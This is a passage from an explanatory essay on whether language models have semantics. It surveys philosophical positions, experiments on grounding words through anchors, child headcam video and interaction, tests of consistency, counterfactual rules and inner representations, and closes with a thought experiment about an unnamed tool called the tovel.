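In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard compares five positions people have defended. He classifies them by whether they attribute meaning to plain language models, to chatbots trained on feedback, or to both, and by whether that meaning consists of inference or reference. Where it includes reference, he also asks whether the source of that reference is inside or outside the system. These questions allow sixteen combinations of answers, most of which seem to have no defenders. The table applies his questions to some of the philosophers and researchers discussed so far.

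| Who | Which systems | Kind of meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | None | None | Readers supply an ersatz meaning |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Models trained on text | Mainly inference | Relations among the model's concepts |
| Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch | Models trained on text | Reference | The history of the words |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Mainly models with preference training | Reference | Information about the world, and what training selected |
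| Søgaard's earlier work | Models trained on text | Inference and reference | Similarity between the model's structure and the world's |

Some of these disagreements are factual. Researchers can find out whether a model's vectors separate the two senses of "bat", whether its states influence what it writes, and how often raters reward false answers. The answers bear on Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument and on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise.

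Other disagreements would remain even if people knew exactly how a model works. Koch could agree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye on every step of its training and still disagree with them about whether a word needs an intention behind it to keep its reference. Piantadosi and Hill could accept that a model's states lack a suitable history and reply that many words don't need one. These disagreements concern what reference and meaning require, and people have to settle them by considering cases such as Luke, Izzy and the photocopier.

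Søgaard favours a sixth position, that both plain models and chatbots have inference and reference, from both internal and external sources. The internal source is more doubtful, because similarity of structure can't by itself settle what a network is about. A network that matches Manhattan's streets also matches drains with the same layout. Similarity could still help to determine which state stands for which street once something else has connected the network with Manhattan.

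How people describe a model's errors depends on what they think meaning requires. Suppose a chatbot writes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If its words have inherited their reference, it has produced a false sentence about a real mathematician, as Luke did. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, its output can't be true or false, and a user who corrects it is correcting only their own interpretation.

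## Can interaction or other kinds of data close the gap?

Someone trying to read Linear B in 1951 could have benefited from more tablets, the meanings of a few words, a view of the storeroom a clerk was describing, or a chance to send the clerk an order and see what he brought. Developers can similarly give a text-only model more text, a few anchors linking words to what they refer to, data from cameras and other sensors, or the ability to act. These supply different things, though people often call them all "grounding".

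### More text

More text adds relations, and each new relation can rule out some ways of swapping items. A learner that has read only that north is opposite south and east is opposite west could swap the two pairs without contradiction. Sentences about sunrises and polar ice would rule that swap out. But more text of the same kind may not help. In the small logical language of T and F, a billion more equations would not show a learner which symbol means true.

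Text is also the only one of the four that records what other people have found out. A system could not learn from camera images, or by moving things around as a robot, that Gödel, not Peano, proved the incompleteness of arithmetic.

Models don't always use all the information in their training text. The survey by van Duijn and colleagues describes a failure from 2024 called the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" often could not infer "B is A". For example, they could name a celebrity's parent, but not the celebrity when given the parent. Adding text that states the fact in reverse can fix such gaps one at a time.

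### How many words need an anchor?

Harnad proposed that some words get their meaning through the senses and that definitions can supply the rest. He and several colleagues later calculated how few words would have to be learned through the senses in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014). They represented four English dictionaries as networks, with an arrow from each word in a definition to the word it defines. A learner can understand a new word once they know every word in its definition.

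Circular definitions prevent a learner from learning every word from a dictionary alone. If a dictionary defines "hot" as "not cold" and "cold" as "not hot", the learner must already know one word to learn the other. A set of words is enough to define the whole dictionary exactly when it contains at least one word from every such circle.

To find the smallest set, the researchers first deleted all the words that appear in no definition, then repeated this until every remaining word appeared in a remaining definition. They called the words left, about a tenth of each dictionary, the kernel. They then used a computer to search the kernel for the smallest set that breaks every circle of definitions.

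| Dictionary | Words counted | Kernel | Smallest set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

In each dictionary, about 1.5 per cent of the words or slightly less could define all the others. The sets found for the two larger dictionaries may not be quite the smallest possible, because the search is very slow. The words in any one set are not special, since each dictionary has a vast number of equally small sets.

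These numbers are probably too low for a real learner. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues counted only the first meaning of each word. They ignored word order and words such as "not" and "of", which assumes the learner already has a grammar. They also assumed that anyone who knows the words in a definition can learn the new word from it, but "a tall tree with toothed leaves" describes a beech as well as an elm.

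In another respect the numbers may be too high, because the calculation uses each definition only to get from the defining words to the word they define. Someone who already knows "zebra" and "horse" could also work out "striped" from the definition of "zebra". A learner that compares whole patterns might need only enough anchors to remove the symmetries, and the irregular railway map needed none.

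### Being told which way is north

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model trained only on text could use anchors in this way. They typed out small grids of zeros with a single 1 in each. A prompt might contain grids with the 1 in the north, east or north-east, each correctly labelled, followed by a grid with the 1 somewhere else, such as the south, for GPT-3 to label. The four main directions form a ring, like the four stations, so two neighbouring anchors are enough to place the others.

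GPT-3 might have memorised labelled grids from the web, so Patel and Pavlick tested it with rotated labels, in which east was called "north", south was called "east", and so on. The rotation preserved the relations among the words but made any memorised labels wrong. In other worlds they assigned the labels at random, which destroyed the relations too. They ran similar tests with words such as "left" and "top", swapping the labels in pairs, and with colour names, where the prompt gave each colour as three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue.

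The table shows how often GPT-3's first answer was right for words that the prompt had not illustrated.

| Words | Original labels | Rotated or swapped | Scrambled | Guessing among the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, top and so on | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

GPT-3 did about as well with rotated labels as with the originals, so memory can't explain its success. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a look-up table could hardly have handled the rotated colours. The model also can't have succeeded just by ruling out words it had already seen, since that would have helped as much in the scrambled worlds. It seems to have used relations among the words that it had learned from text. The much smaller GPT-2 models mostly did no better than guessing on the directions.

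Still, more than two-thirds of GPT-3's first answers were wrong. The colour test also used more than a few anchors, with 63 labelled colours in each prompt. The scoring was generous too, with "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red".

An anchor supplies something that more text of the same kind may never supply, as we would expect if the pattern is symmetrical. But these anchors connected words only to typed zeros and lists of numbers. If someone had used a compass to label the grids, "north" would have been connected to the actual north, but the compass would have supplied that connection.

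### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

Sensor data can connect words to things without anyone choosing examples to label. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used recordings from a camera that a boy wore on his head at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video covered about 1 per cent of his waking life and included 37,500 transcribed utterances, such as "you want to pour that in the bucket?"

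One part of their network turns a video frame into an embedding v, and another turns an utterance into an embedding u. In the usual form of this training, the loss for each frame is

−log [ exp(v·u / τ) / Σ exp(v·uⱼ / τ) ]

where u is the utterance that went with the frame, the sum covers all the utterances in the current batch, and τ is a constant. The product v·u is larger when the two embeddings are more alike. This is the same kind of loss as in next-word prediction, except that the network picks out the right utterance instead of the right word. Training therefore moves frames closer to what people said at the time and further from what they said at other times.

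Vong and colleagues then gave the network a word, such as "ball", and four frames to choose from. It chose the right frame 61.6 per cent of the time, where chance is 25 per cent. When they shuffled the utterances before training, so that each was paired with an arbitrary frame, the score fell to 26.7 per cent. The shuffled data contained the same pictures and sentences, so the network needed information about which went together. GeoWarP can match images with captions without that information, but it searches for similar patterns directly and starts from embeddings that other models learned from far more data.

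The network was right only 34.7 per cent of the time on photographs of unfamiliar objects against a white background, so most of what it had learned didn't carry over to pictures unlike the boy's surroundings. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning Through a Child’s Egocentric Input* (Vong and Lake, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same boy and two other children. The best networks for the three children scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent on frames from the child they had trained on. The lowest score was for a child whose parents often talked about things that weren't in view.

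Much of the remaining difficulty seems to be visual, since connecting a word to an object is apparently much easier for a system that can already pick out the object. Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, trained similar networks on 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. The score on the white-background photographs rose to 81.6 per cent when the image-processing part had first trained on 1.7 billion internet pictures without accompanying text. The score was far lower when that part had learned only from the children's videos.

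People often talk about things that aren't present, and according to an automatic check, only about 10 per cent of the utterances referred to something visible in the frame. Training on those alone raised the score to 88.8 per cent, while training on the rest lowered it sharply.

These networks show what is in the recordings but are poor models of how children learn. By their first birthday, children have had more hours of experience than all the videos contain, yet they recognise few of the test words. In their second year they improve much faster than the networks. Researchers have answered the criticism that the networks are trained on everything many times in random order. The network in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) learned words from a single pass through one child's recordings, in the order they were made.

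Sensor data are also useful because they include what people don't bother to say. Film characters rarely mention that elephants are grey, but nearly every photograph of an elephant shows it.

### How a network links a word to a scene

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined how a network forms such links as it trains. They used transcripts of conversations with young children that include notes on the scene, such as "takes book from mother". They gave every word two unrelated code numbers, one for the notes and one for speech, so at the start of training "book" in the notes was no more connected to the spoken word "book" than to any other spoken word.

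To test the network, they compared the probability it gave to the spoken word "book" after "I love this" when the notes mentioned a book and when they mentioned something else, such as a toy. They measured the benefit of the right scene as

log P("book" | book in the scene) − log P("book" | toy in the scene)

and averaged it over many words and contexts. The benefit grew steadily during training. Early on, it depended largely on how often a word's two forms had appeared near each other, but this mattered less later, so the network had learned more than which words occur together.

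The link depended on a few attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. In a twelve-layer network, about seven heads, mostly in the middle layers, carried information from "book" in the notes to the point just before the spoken word. Switching them off raised the average loss from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of other heads left it almost unchanged at 4.76. Wu and colleagues got a similar result when they replaced the notes with photographs.

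This is good evidence that the network uses the scene to predict the word. Wu and colleagues go further, saying they found the kind of causal link that Harnad's account of grounding requires. But the link they tested runs from one part of the network's input to its output, while the link Harnad had in mind starts with the book itself. A person who saw a book and wrote the word down connected the book to the transcripts, and a camera connected it to the photographs.

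### Are pixels only more data?

A digital photograph is a list of numbers, so adding photographs may seem to give a model only more symbols to interpret. Searle made this objection to the robot reply. Newman's argument also applies, because someone could reinterpret the pixels along with the words without changing any relation between them.

One answer is that the objection would also apply to people. The brain receives only a pattern of nerve signals from the eyes, yet nobody concludes from this that a child can't see a ball. Searle would reply that brains have powers that computers lack, but that would be an objection to computers rather than to pixels as a kind of data.

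A better answer is that the origin of the numbers matters, not their format. If a ball rolls away, the camera's next frame changes whatever anyone believes about the ball, while a written description changes only if somebody notices and decides to mention it. If Lewis's reply to Putnam is right, this difference can affect what a symbol refers to even if the learner can't detect the difference.

On this view, cameras and text differ partly in degree. Text also depends on the world, through the people who wrote it, and someone who thinks words inherit their reference will say that a text-only model is already connected to balls. A camera makes the connection more direct. It doesn't answer someone who thinks meaning requires conscious experience, because having a camera doesn't show that a system experiences anything.

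### Two lamps

Even with perfect cameras, watching cannot always show what causes what. Suppose a control panel has a red lamp and a green lamp. Each is on half the time, and 80 per cent of the time they are both on or both off. Perhaps the red lamp affects the green one, the green lamp affects the red one, or a hidden circuit affects both. All three arrangements could produce the same record, so watching for longer would not tell them apart. They differ only in what happens when someone turns on one of the lamps by hand.

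| Arrangement | Green is on when red happens to be on | Green is on after someone turns on red | Red is on after someone turns on green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red affects green | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Green affects red | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| A hidden circuit affects both | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Researchers write the probability in the first column of numbers as P(green | red) and the one in the second as P(green | do(red)). In general, no amount of data about the first probability determines the second without further assumptions. Observers can sometimes justify those assumptions, for instance if one lamp always comes on slightly before the other.

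In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that a system needs no grounding to predict text but must interact with an environment to understand causes. The lamp example supports part of this, but a learner can also read about other people's experiments. A text-only model could learn from a repair manual that the green lamp goes out when someone removes the red bulb. The learner must act for itself to answer questions that nobody has tested or written about.

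Ma and Narayanan add that the environment doesn't have to be physical, as long as it responds consistently. This is plausible for words like "file" and "folder", because an AI agent working on a computer can create, move and delete the things they refer to. It has no such contact with coconuts, so interaction may close the gap for some words but not others.

### What a capable agent must have learned

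Two theorems work in the opposite direction, from how well a system acts to what it must have learned. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers agents that must make decisions after something in their environment changes, when they know what has changed. It proves that an agent whose decisions stay close to the best possible, across a wide enough range of changes, must have learned an approximately correct causal model of the things that matter to those decisions. Suppose someone bets on the green lamp after an engineer has set the red lamp to stay on. They should put the chance of green at 80 per cent if red affects green, but at 50 per cent in the other two arrangements. Bets on the red lamp, with the green one set to stay on, would distinguish those two.

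*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that can reach many different goals in an environment that doesn't change. It shows how to work out such an agent's model of its environment from its choices alone, by giving the agent a series of either-or goals.

Suppose a robot knows that a door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. Someone asks it to choose between two goals for its next ten pushes: the door opens more than k times, or it opens at most k times. The robot commits to a goal with its first action. If k is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with a 65 per cent chance of success. If k is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62 per cent chance. The robot therefore switches goals when k goes from 6 to 7, which shows that it expects the door to open about seven times in ten.

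Let P be the true probability that an action has a certain result, and n the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle. If its chance of reaching any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a door opens half the time. An agent that is half as successful as the best possible one on goals of up to 101 steps must estimate that probability to within 0.1. An agent can therefore be quite unreliable and still need a good model, if its goals have enough steps.

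The result doesn't hold for agents whose goals concern only the immediate effect of their next action. Such an agent can know which of two buttons is more likely to work without knowing either probability. Richens and colleagues also assumed that the agent can observe everything relevant in its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this assumption.

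These theorems make competent action good evidence of an accurate model, including a causal one. They don't show what the model is about, because the researchers describe the goals in terms of doors and pushes from the outset. A robot in a real kitchen and a program in a perfect simulation of it could make the same choices, but only the robot's successes and failures would depend on real doors. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of how training gives a state its function, that dependence could mean that the robot's states are about those doors.

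### Sperm whales

Biologists face a similar problem with sperm whales, which exchange short patterns of clicks called codas. In *Contextual and Combinatorial Structure in Sperm Whale Vocalisations* (2024), Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues analysed 8,719 codas from whales near the Caribbean island of Dominica. They identified 18 rhythms and five tempos, which the whales combine with two other features. A whale may gradually lengthen or shorten its codas over an exchange, often in step with another whale, and it sometimes adds an extra click. In 2025, Gašper Beguš and colleagues reported that codas also differ in sound frequency, somewhat as human vowels do.

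The same year, researchers from Project CETI, which is trying to translate the whales' communication, presented WhAM, a network that generates artificial codas. WhAM is an example of structure without a translation, because its builders don't know what the codas mean.

Some sperm whale codas vary between clans and probably signal which clan a whale belongs to, but as of 2026 nobody had translated the rest or shown that they work like words. Sharma and colleagues described the structure of codas with terms borrowed from music, such as "tempo" and "ornamentation". That structure doesn't settle whether codas work like words, because music also combines its elements in complex ways and mostly doesn't refer to anything.

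More recordings would help describe the patterns more precisely. Researchers can also attach sensors that record how deep a whale is and what it is doing when it calls. If one coda often came just before a group dived, it would be a candidate for an anchor. But as with the two lamps, the coda might cause the dive, or both might happen because the whales are hungry.

Playback experiments can distinguish these possibilities. In a 1980 study, Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler played recorded alarm calls to vervet monkeys in Kenya when no predator was present. Leopard calls sent monkeys on the ground into the trees, eagle calls made them look up, and snake calls made them look down. The calls alone were therefore enough to produce the responses.

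Researchers could similarly play a coda to whales that show no other sign of diving, then replay it with only the tempo changed or the extra click removed. If the whales responded differently, that feature would matter to them. If they didn't respond at all, the result would be hard to interpret, since the recording might sound wrong to them or come from a whale they don't know.

Even a clear response would not show exactly what a signal means. If monkeys climb a tree when they hear a call, the call might mean "leopard" or "climb". Playing it to monkeys already in a tree could help, because they would have no need to climb but might still look around for a leopard. Researchers would need to run similar tests on a whale coda in many situations before they could say with confidence what it meant.

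## What observations would tell structure alone from structure with meaning?

Playing a coda to whales is informative only if researchers know which responses would count for or against a meaning. The same is true of tests on language models. Researchers look for different evidence depending on their theory of meaning.

| What meaning requires | What would count as evidence | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
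| The right role in inference (Piantadosi and Hill) | Good inferences in unfamiliar cases, made without a list of stored answers | Behaviour and inner mechanism |
| A grasp of intents, which text doesn't display (Bender and Koller) | Whether text-only models fail a sensitive enough test | Behaviour |
| A link through the senses, at least for some words (Harnad) | Picking out the things that words name | Behaviour beyond text, and the mechanism behind it |
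| A history that leads back to the thing (Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch) | Records of where the training text came from | Causal history |
| A state that training selected to carry information (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | The state carries the information, and training kept it for that reason | Inner mechanism and causal history |
| Intentions and beliefs (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | Inner states that explain a sentence as a thought explains what a person says | Inner mechanism |
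| Causal powers like the brain's (Searle) | No answer the system gives, and no fact about its program | Nothing at all, if the system is only a program |

People who accept different theories of meaning could agree about the result of every experiment and still disagree about whether a model means anything. An experiment can help decide between two theories only where they predict different results.

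### A machine that looks everything up

Behaviour is the easiest thing to observe, but Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that it can't settle whether a system is intelligent. Block imagines programmers who want a machine to hold a typed conversation for an hour. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in that time, so in principle the programmers could list every one in which the machine's side makes sense. To give the machine a consistent personality, they write down what Block's Aunt Bertha might say. The machine then works as follows:

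1. Someone types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The person types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

The machine would give a sensible answer to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers had done all the thinking in advance. He compared it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

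One objection is that the list would be impossibly long. Block estimated very roughly that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible to refute the claim that intelligence *is* the capacity to answer sensibly. This is a good reply if the question is how to define intelligence, but anyone examining a real system can take its limited memory into account. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B holds about 6.5 trillion bits, so it can't contain anything like Block's list.

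Adding a memory limit to the definition would exclude the machine, but it would also concede Block's main point, that intelligence depends partly on a system's inner processes. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not how it works inside, shows that it lacks intelligence.

A real model could still store answers to the most likely questions, so unfamiliar questions are more informative. But a crude shortcut can also answer an unfamiliar question correctly. *Representation in large language models* describes a translator that files words by their pairs of neighbouring letters. It has learned that "kitten" is *chaton* in French. Given "kitty", which shares the pairs *ki*, *it* and *tt* with "kitten", it correctly answers *chaton*. The same method would also translate "mitten" as *chaton*. A good test needs words like "mitten", for which the shortcut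 and the meaning lead to different answers.

### The same question in other words

Rewording a question changes its form but keeps its meaning. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, used this to test a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The model paraphrased each question in English or translated it into German, Italian, Dutch or Swedish, then answered both versions. Because the model had produced the second version itself, it should have been able to treat the two as equivalent.

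The researchers compared the two answers with each other as well as with the truth. A model that gives Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in both English and German is wrong but consistent. On questions about Olympic downhill medallists, GPT-3.5's answers to the original and the English paraphrase agreed 61.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked the original question twice, the answers agreed 88.9 per cent of the time, so chance variation explains only part of the inconsistency. When asked who won the women's bronze medal in 1988, the model named Brigitte Oertli for one wording and Karin Dedler for the other.

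If a model gives the same correct answer in two languages, that is fairly weak evidence of a shared meaning, because it could have learned the answer separately in each. Making the same mistake in both is more informative, just as a teacher who suspects copying looks for matching wrong answers. Ohmer and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was generally more consistent on tasks it did well, and concluded that some of its consistency probably didn't come from a shared meaning.

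GPT-3.5 is now very old, so we can't apply these figures to current models. Even perfect consistency would show only that different wordings lead to the same or equivalent inner states, not what those states are about.

### Defining a word and using it

A teacher may ask a student to define a sonnet and conclude from a good definition that the student understands sonnets. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that this works because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and a good exam question will reveal most of them. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, a correct definition is much weaker evidence that it understands the concept.

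Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined 94.2 per cent of the concepts correctly. After each correct definition, the researchers asked the model to classify examples, write its own and edit an existing one. The models misclassified about 27 per cent of the examples, where guessing would get half wrong, and failed about 40 per cent of the writing and editing tasks. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then said that the word didn't rhyme.

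In a separate test, models produced examples or non-examples of a concept and later judged whether their own examples fitted it. GPT-4o's judgement conflicted with its earlier output about 32 per cent of the time. The rate was about 2 per cent for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason before answering. But DeepSeek-R1 failed 52 per cent of the editing tasks, so a model can be very consistent about a concept and still misapply it.

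Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. The results clearly show that a good definition is a poor guide to what these models could do. They show less clearly that the mistakes are unlike any a person would make. To show that the tasks weren't too hard, the researchers gave examples of mistakes they thought nobody who understood the concept would make, but people's scores on the same tasks would be stronger evidence. Some of the literary tasks also depend on how words sound, so a model that has only read words may fail at rhyme without being confused about what a rhyme is. The models tested are all well behind those of late 2026.

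The study matters most to people who think a concept's meaning is its role in inference, because applying the concept is part of that role. It matters less for reference, because someone can misclassify a sonnet and still be talking about sonnets, as Luke was talking about Peano.

### Changing the rules

Researchers can also keep the words of a task and change its rules. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 15 is 42, but in base 9, where you carry at nine instead of ten, it is 43. A system that relies on remembered sums will probably answer 42. According to *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025), Wu and colleagues tested the largest models available in 2024 on base-9 sums and similar variations. The models did better than chance but clearly worse than on the ordinary tasks. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that when the rules contradicted what small models had learned, accuracy fell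 from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 64.2 to 36 per cent for one with 3 billion.

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, set a harder task for three much stronger models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one imaginary world, force produces speed instead of acceleration, so F = mv replaces F = ma. A block moves at full speed the moment someone pulls it and stops as soon as they let go. The models read twelve everyday observations of this kind and had to work out the rules without using words such as "velocity" or "inertia". They then had to restate the rules precisely and predict outcomes in new situations.

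The models passed 6 of 15 trials under strict scoring, which failed a trial for a single wrong step or a badly organised set of rules. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five of its trials but failed three because its rules were repetitive or poorly connected. Gemini fell back on ordinary physics in four of its five trials.

In another world, where every measurable quantity loses 1 per cent of its value each second, no model passed any trial. The models nearly always predicted correctly whether something would increase or decrease, but they often calculated the amount with a relation from real physics. In each world, when a trial contained an error, the model wrongly reported none at least two-thirds of the time when it reviewed its own work.

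*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested some of the same models on open-ended questions about what would follow if some fact were different. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11. The models did better on scientific questions, where fairly stable laws determine the consequences.

These results suggest that stronger models can often reason from unfamiliar rules but still tend to revert to familiar ones. How much this counts against their understanding depends on how often people who understand physics make the same mistakes. A perfect score would show that a model can work out a new structure and reason within it, but it wouldn't establish reference, because there is no world with F = mv for the rules to be about.

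### Looking inside

Very different processes can lead to the same good answers. One network that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly, for instance, had not learned Newton's law. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for deciding whether an inner state represents a property, such as whether a noun is singular:

1. **Information:** the state carries information about the property.
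2. **Use:** the system uses this information to do its task.
3. **Misrepresentation:** the state can be wrong about the property.

A probe can test for information. If Z is the property and h is the state, the information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

This is how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the property. If half the nouns are singular and half are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit. The probe's average loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, H(Z | h), so a probe with a loss of 0.1 bits shows that the state carries at least 0.9 bits of information about the property. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representing something only required carrying information about it, nothing special would prevent language models from representing the world.

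A model may not use all the information a probe can find in it, so researchers test for use by removing the information and checking whether the model does worse. In Harding's example, "The man with the children ___ at us", BERT correctly rates "waves" as more likely than "wave". If this is because BERT represents "man" as singular, removing that information should make the two verbs about equally likely. But the same thing might happen if the removal also damaged BERT's representation of the sentence's grammar, because BERT could then no longer match the verb to "man" rather than "children". Harding therefore recommends using other probes to check that the rest of the information is still there.

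Researchers test for misrepresentation by correcting a state that seems wrong and checking whether the output improves. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that its state represents "waltzes" as a verb. If changing the state from "verb" to "noun" makes BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, the suspicion was probably right.

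The Othello experiments are good evidence that the model has information about the board and uses it, because probes could recover the board and changing the encoded board changed the predicted moves. Beckmann and colleagues came close to testing for misrepresentation with their taxi model. When they strengthened the signal for the correct intersection, the model treated equivalent routes more alike.

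Misrepresentation is the most disputed criterion. *Representation in large language models* argues that errors in a representation need not explain failures. A driver who stays on the highways can do well with a map that gets all the smaller streets wrong, and someone who holds an accurate map upside down will get lost. *Use and usability* (2026) adds that whether a state is wrong depends on what we assume it is for. When a frog snaps at a pellet, its state is wrong if we assume it is for detecting flies, but not if we assume it is for detecting small moving objects.

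The same problem arises when researchers correct a state, because they must already know the correct value. For "waltzes", English grammar determines that value. For a network trained on routes that fit both Manhattan's streets and a set of drains, a researcher could label the states as intersections or as pipe junctions. All three tests would give the same results with either set of labels.

### What no test of the system alone could show

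Suppose one photographer takes a picture of Anna and another takes one of her identical twin, Beth, in the same clothes and light, and the two prints match in every detail. One is still a picture of Anna and the other a picture of Beth, because of who was in front of the camera. Nobody could tell which was which by examining the prints.

Two physically identical computers could likewise refer to different things if reference depends partly on history, as Twin Earth suggests. They would respond in the same way to any input, probe or intervention, or with the same probabilities if chance is involved, so no test of the computers in isolation could reveal the difference.

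The function of a device like the smoke alarm also depends on its history. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a thermometer with a rock. Both can carry information about the temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of showing it.

This kind of history is often observable. Developers can keep records of their training data and trace a sentence about Canberra to people who have been there. They can also retrain a copy of a model on altered data or with different rewards to find out why training produced a particular state. But this evidence wouldn't persuade an internalist, who thinks physically identical systems mean the same things whatever their histories.

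### A tool with no name

Several of these tests could be combined in one experiment. Suppose a workshop makes an unusual tool for opening a sluice gate in a certain village. People who have handled the tool write about it, mentioning in different places that the ring is at the short end, that there are three notches, and that the notches face away from the hook. They never give the tool a name or publish a picture of it. Researchers include these texts in a model's training data. They also make seven variants of the tool, so that the eight tools cover every combination of the three features:

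- the ring is at the short end or the long end
- there are two notches or three
- the notches face towards the hook or away from it.

The researchers then tell the system that the tool for opening the village's sluice gate is called the "tovel", and ask it to pick out the tovel. They don't describe how the tool looks, so the system has to rely on what it learned in training. One version of the system has a camera and has learned words such as "ring" and "notch" from captioned pictures of other things. It is like Harnad's child, who knows horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra. A text-only version gets a list of each tool's measurements instead.

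A guess would be right one time in eight. If the researchers repeated the experiment with twenty tools, each with seven variants, a system that guessed would get 2.5 right on average, and eight or more only about once in 500 attempts. They should also test a copy of the system trained without the descriptions. If that copy did better than chance, something about the tools must reveal the answer.

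If the text-only system did no better than chance, the result would fit Bender and Koller's prediction, and Piantadosi and Hill would have to explain why the descriptions hadn't given the system a usable concept. But the system might have failed to remember a few scattered sentences, or it might be bad at geometry. Giving it the descriptions again during the test would help distinguish these explanations. The failure wouldn't count against the view that words inherit their reference, since Putnam could refer to elms without being able to pick one out.

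If the text-only system succeeded, Piantadosi and Hill could reasonably say that it had learned a concept from text and applied it to a new case. Bender and Koller would have to accept that a system trained only on form can do more than they expected, but could reply that a list of measurements is also form. Harnad could add that whoever measured the tools had connected the numbers to them. Success with the camera would answer Harnad's objection better, because the system would be picking out the tool itself. If the text-only version succeeded but the camera version failed, the likely cause would be trouble recognizing rings and notches by sight, not a fault in what the system had learned about the tovel.

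Neither result would change Searle's mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would want to know whether anything inside the system worked like an intention to use "tovel" for that tool, and the system's choice alone wouldn't show that.

Researchers could then apply Harding's criteria. They would train a probe to read the number of notches from the system's state when it processes the word "tovel", then change the state so that the probe reads two notches instead of three. If the system uses this information, it should now choose the otherwise identical tool with two notches. When the system chose the wrong tool, they could correct the state and check whether it then chose the right one. Good results would support Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition, that the state carries information about the tool. Their second condition would also require evidence that training had kept the state because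 it carried that information.

Finally, the researchers could add an exact copy of the tovel, made in another workshop that none of the writers had visited. The system could only guess which was the original, and so could a person who hadn't kept track of them. Someone who thinks a word's reference depends on its history would still say that the training texts were about the original. The researchers would have to ask the people who had handled the original which one it was.
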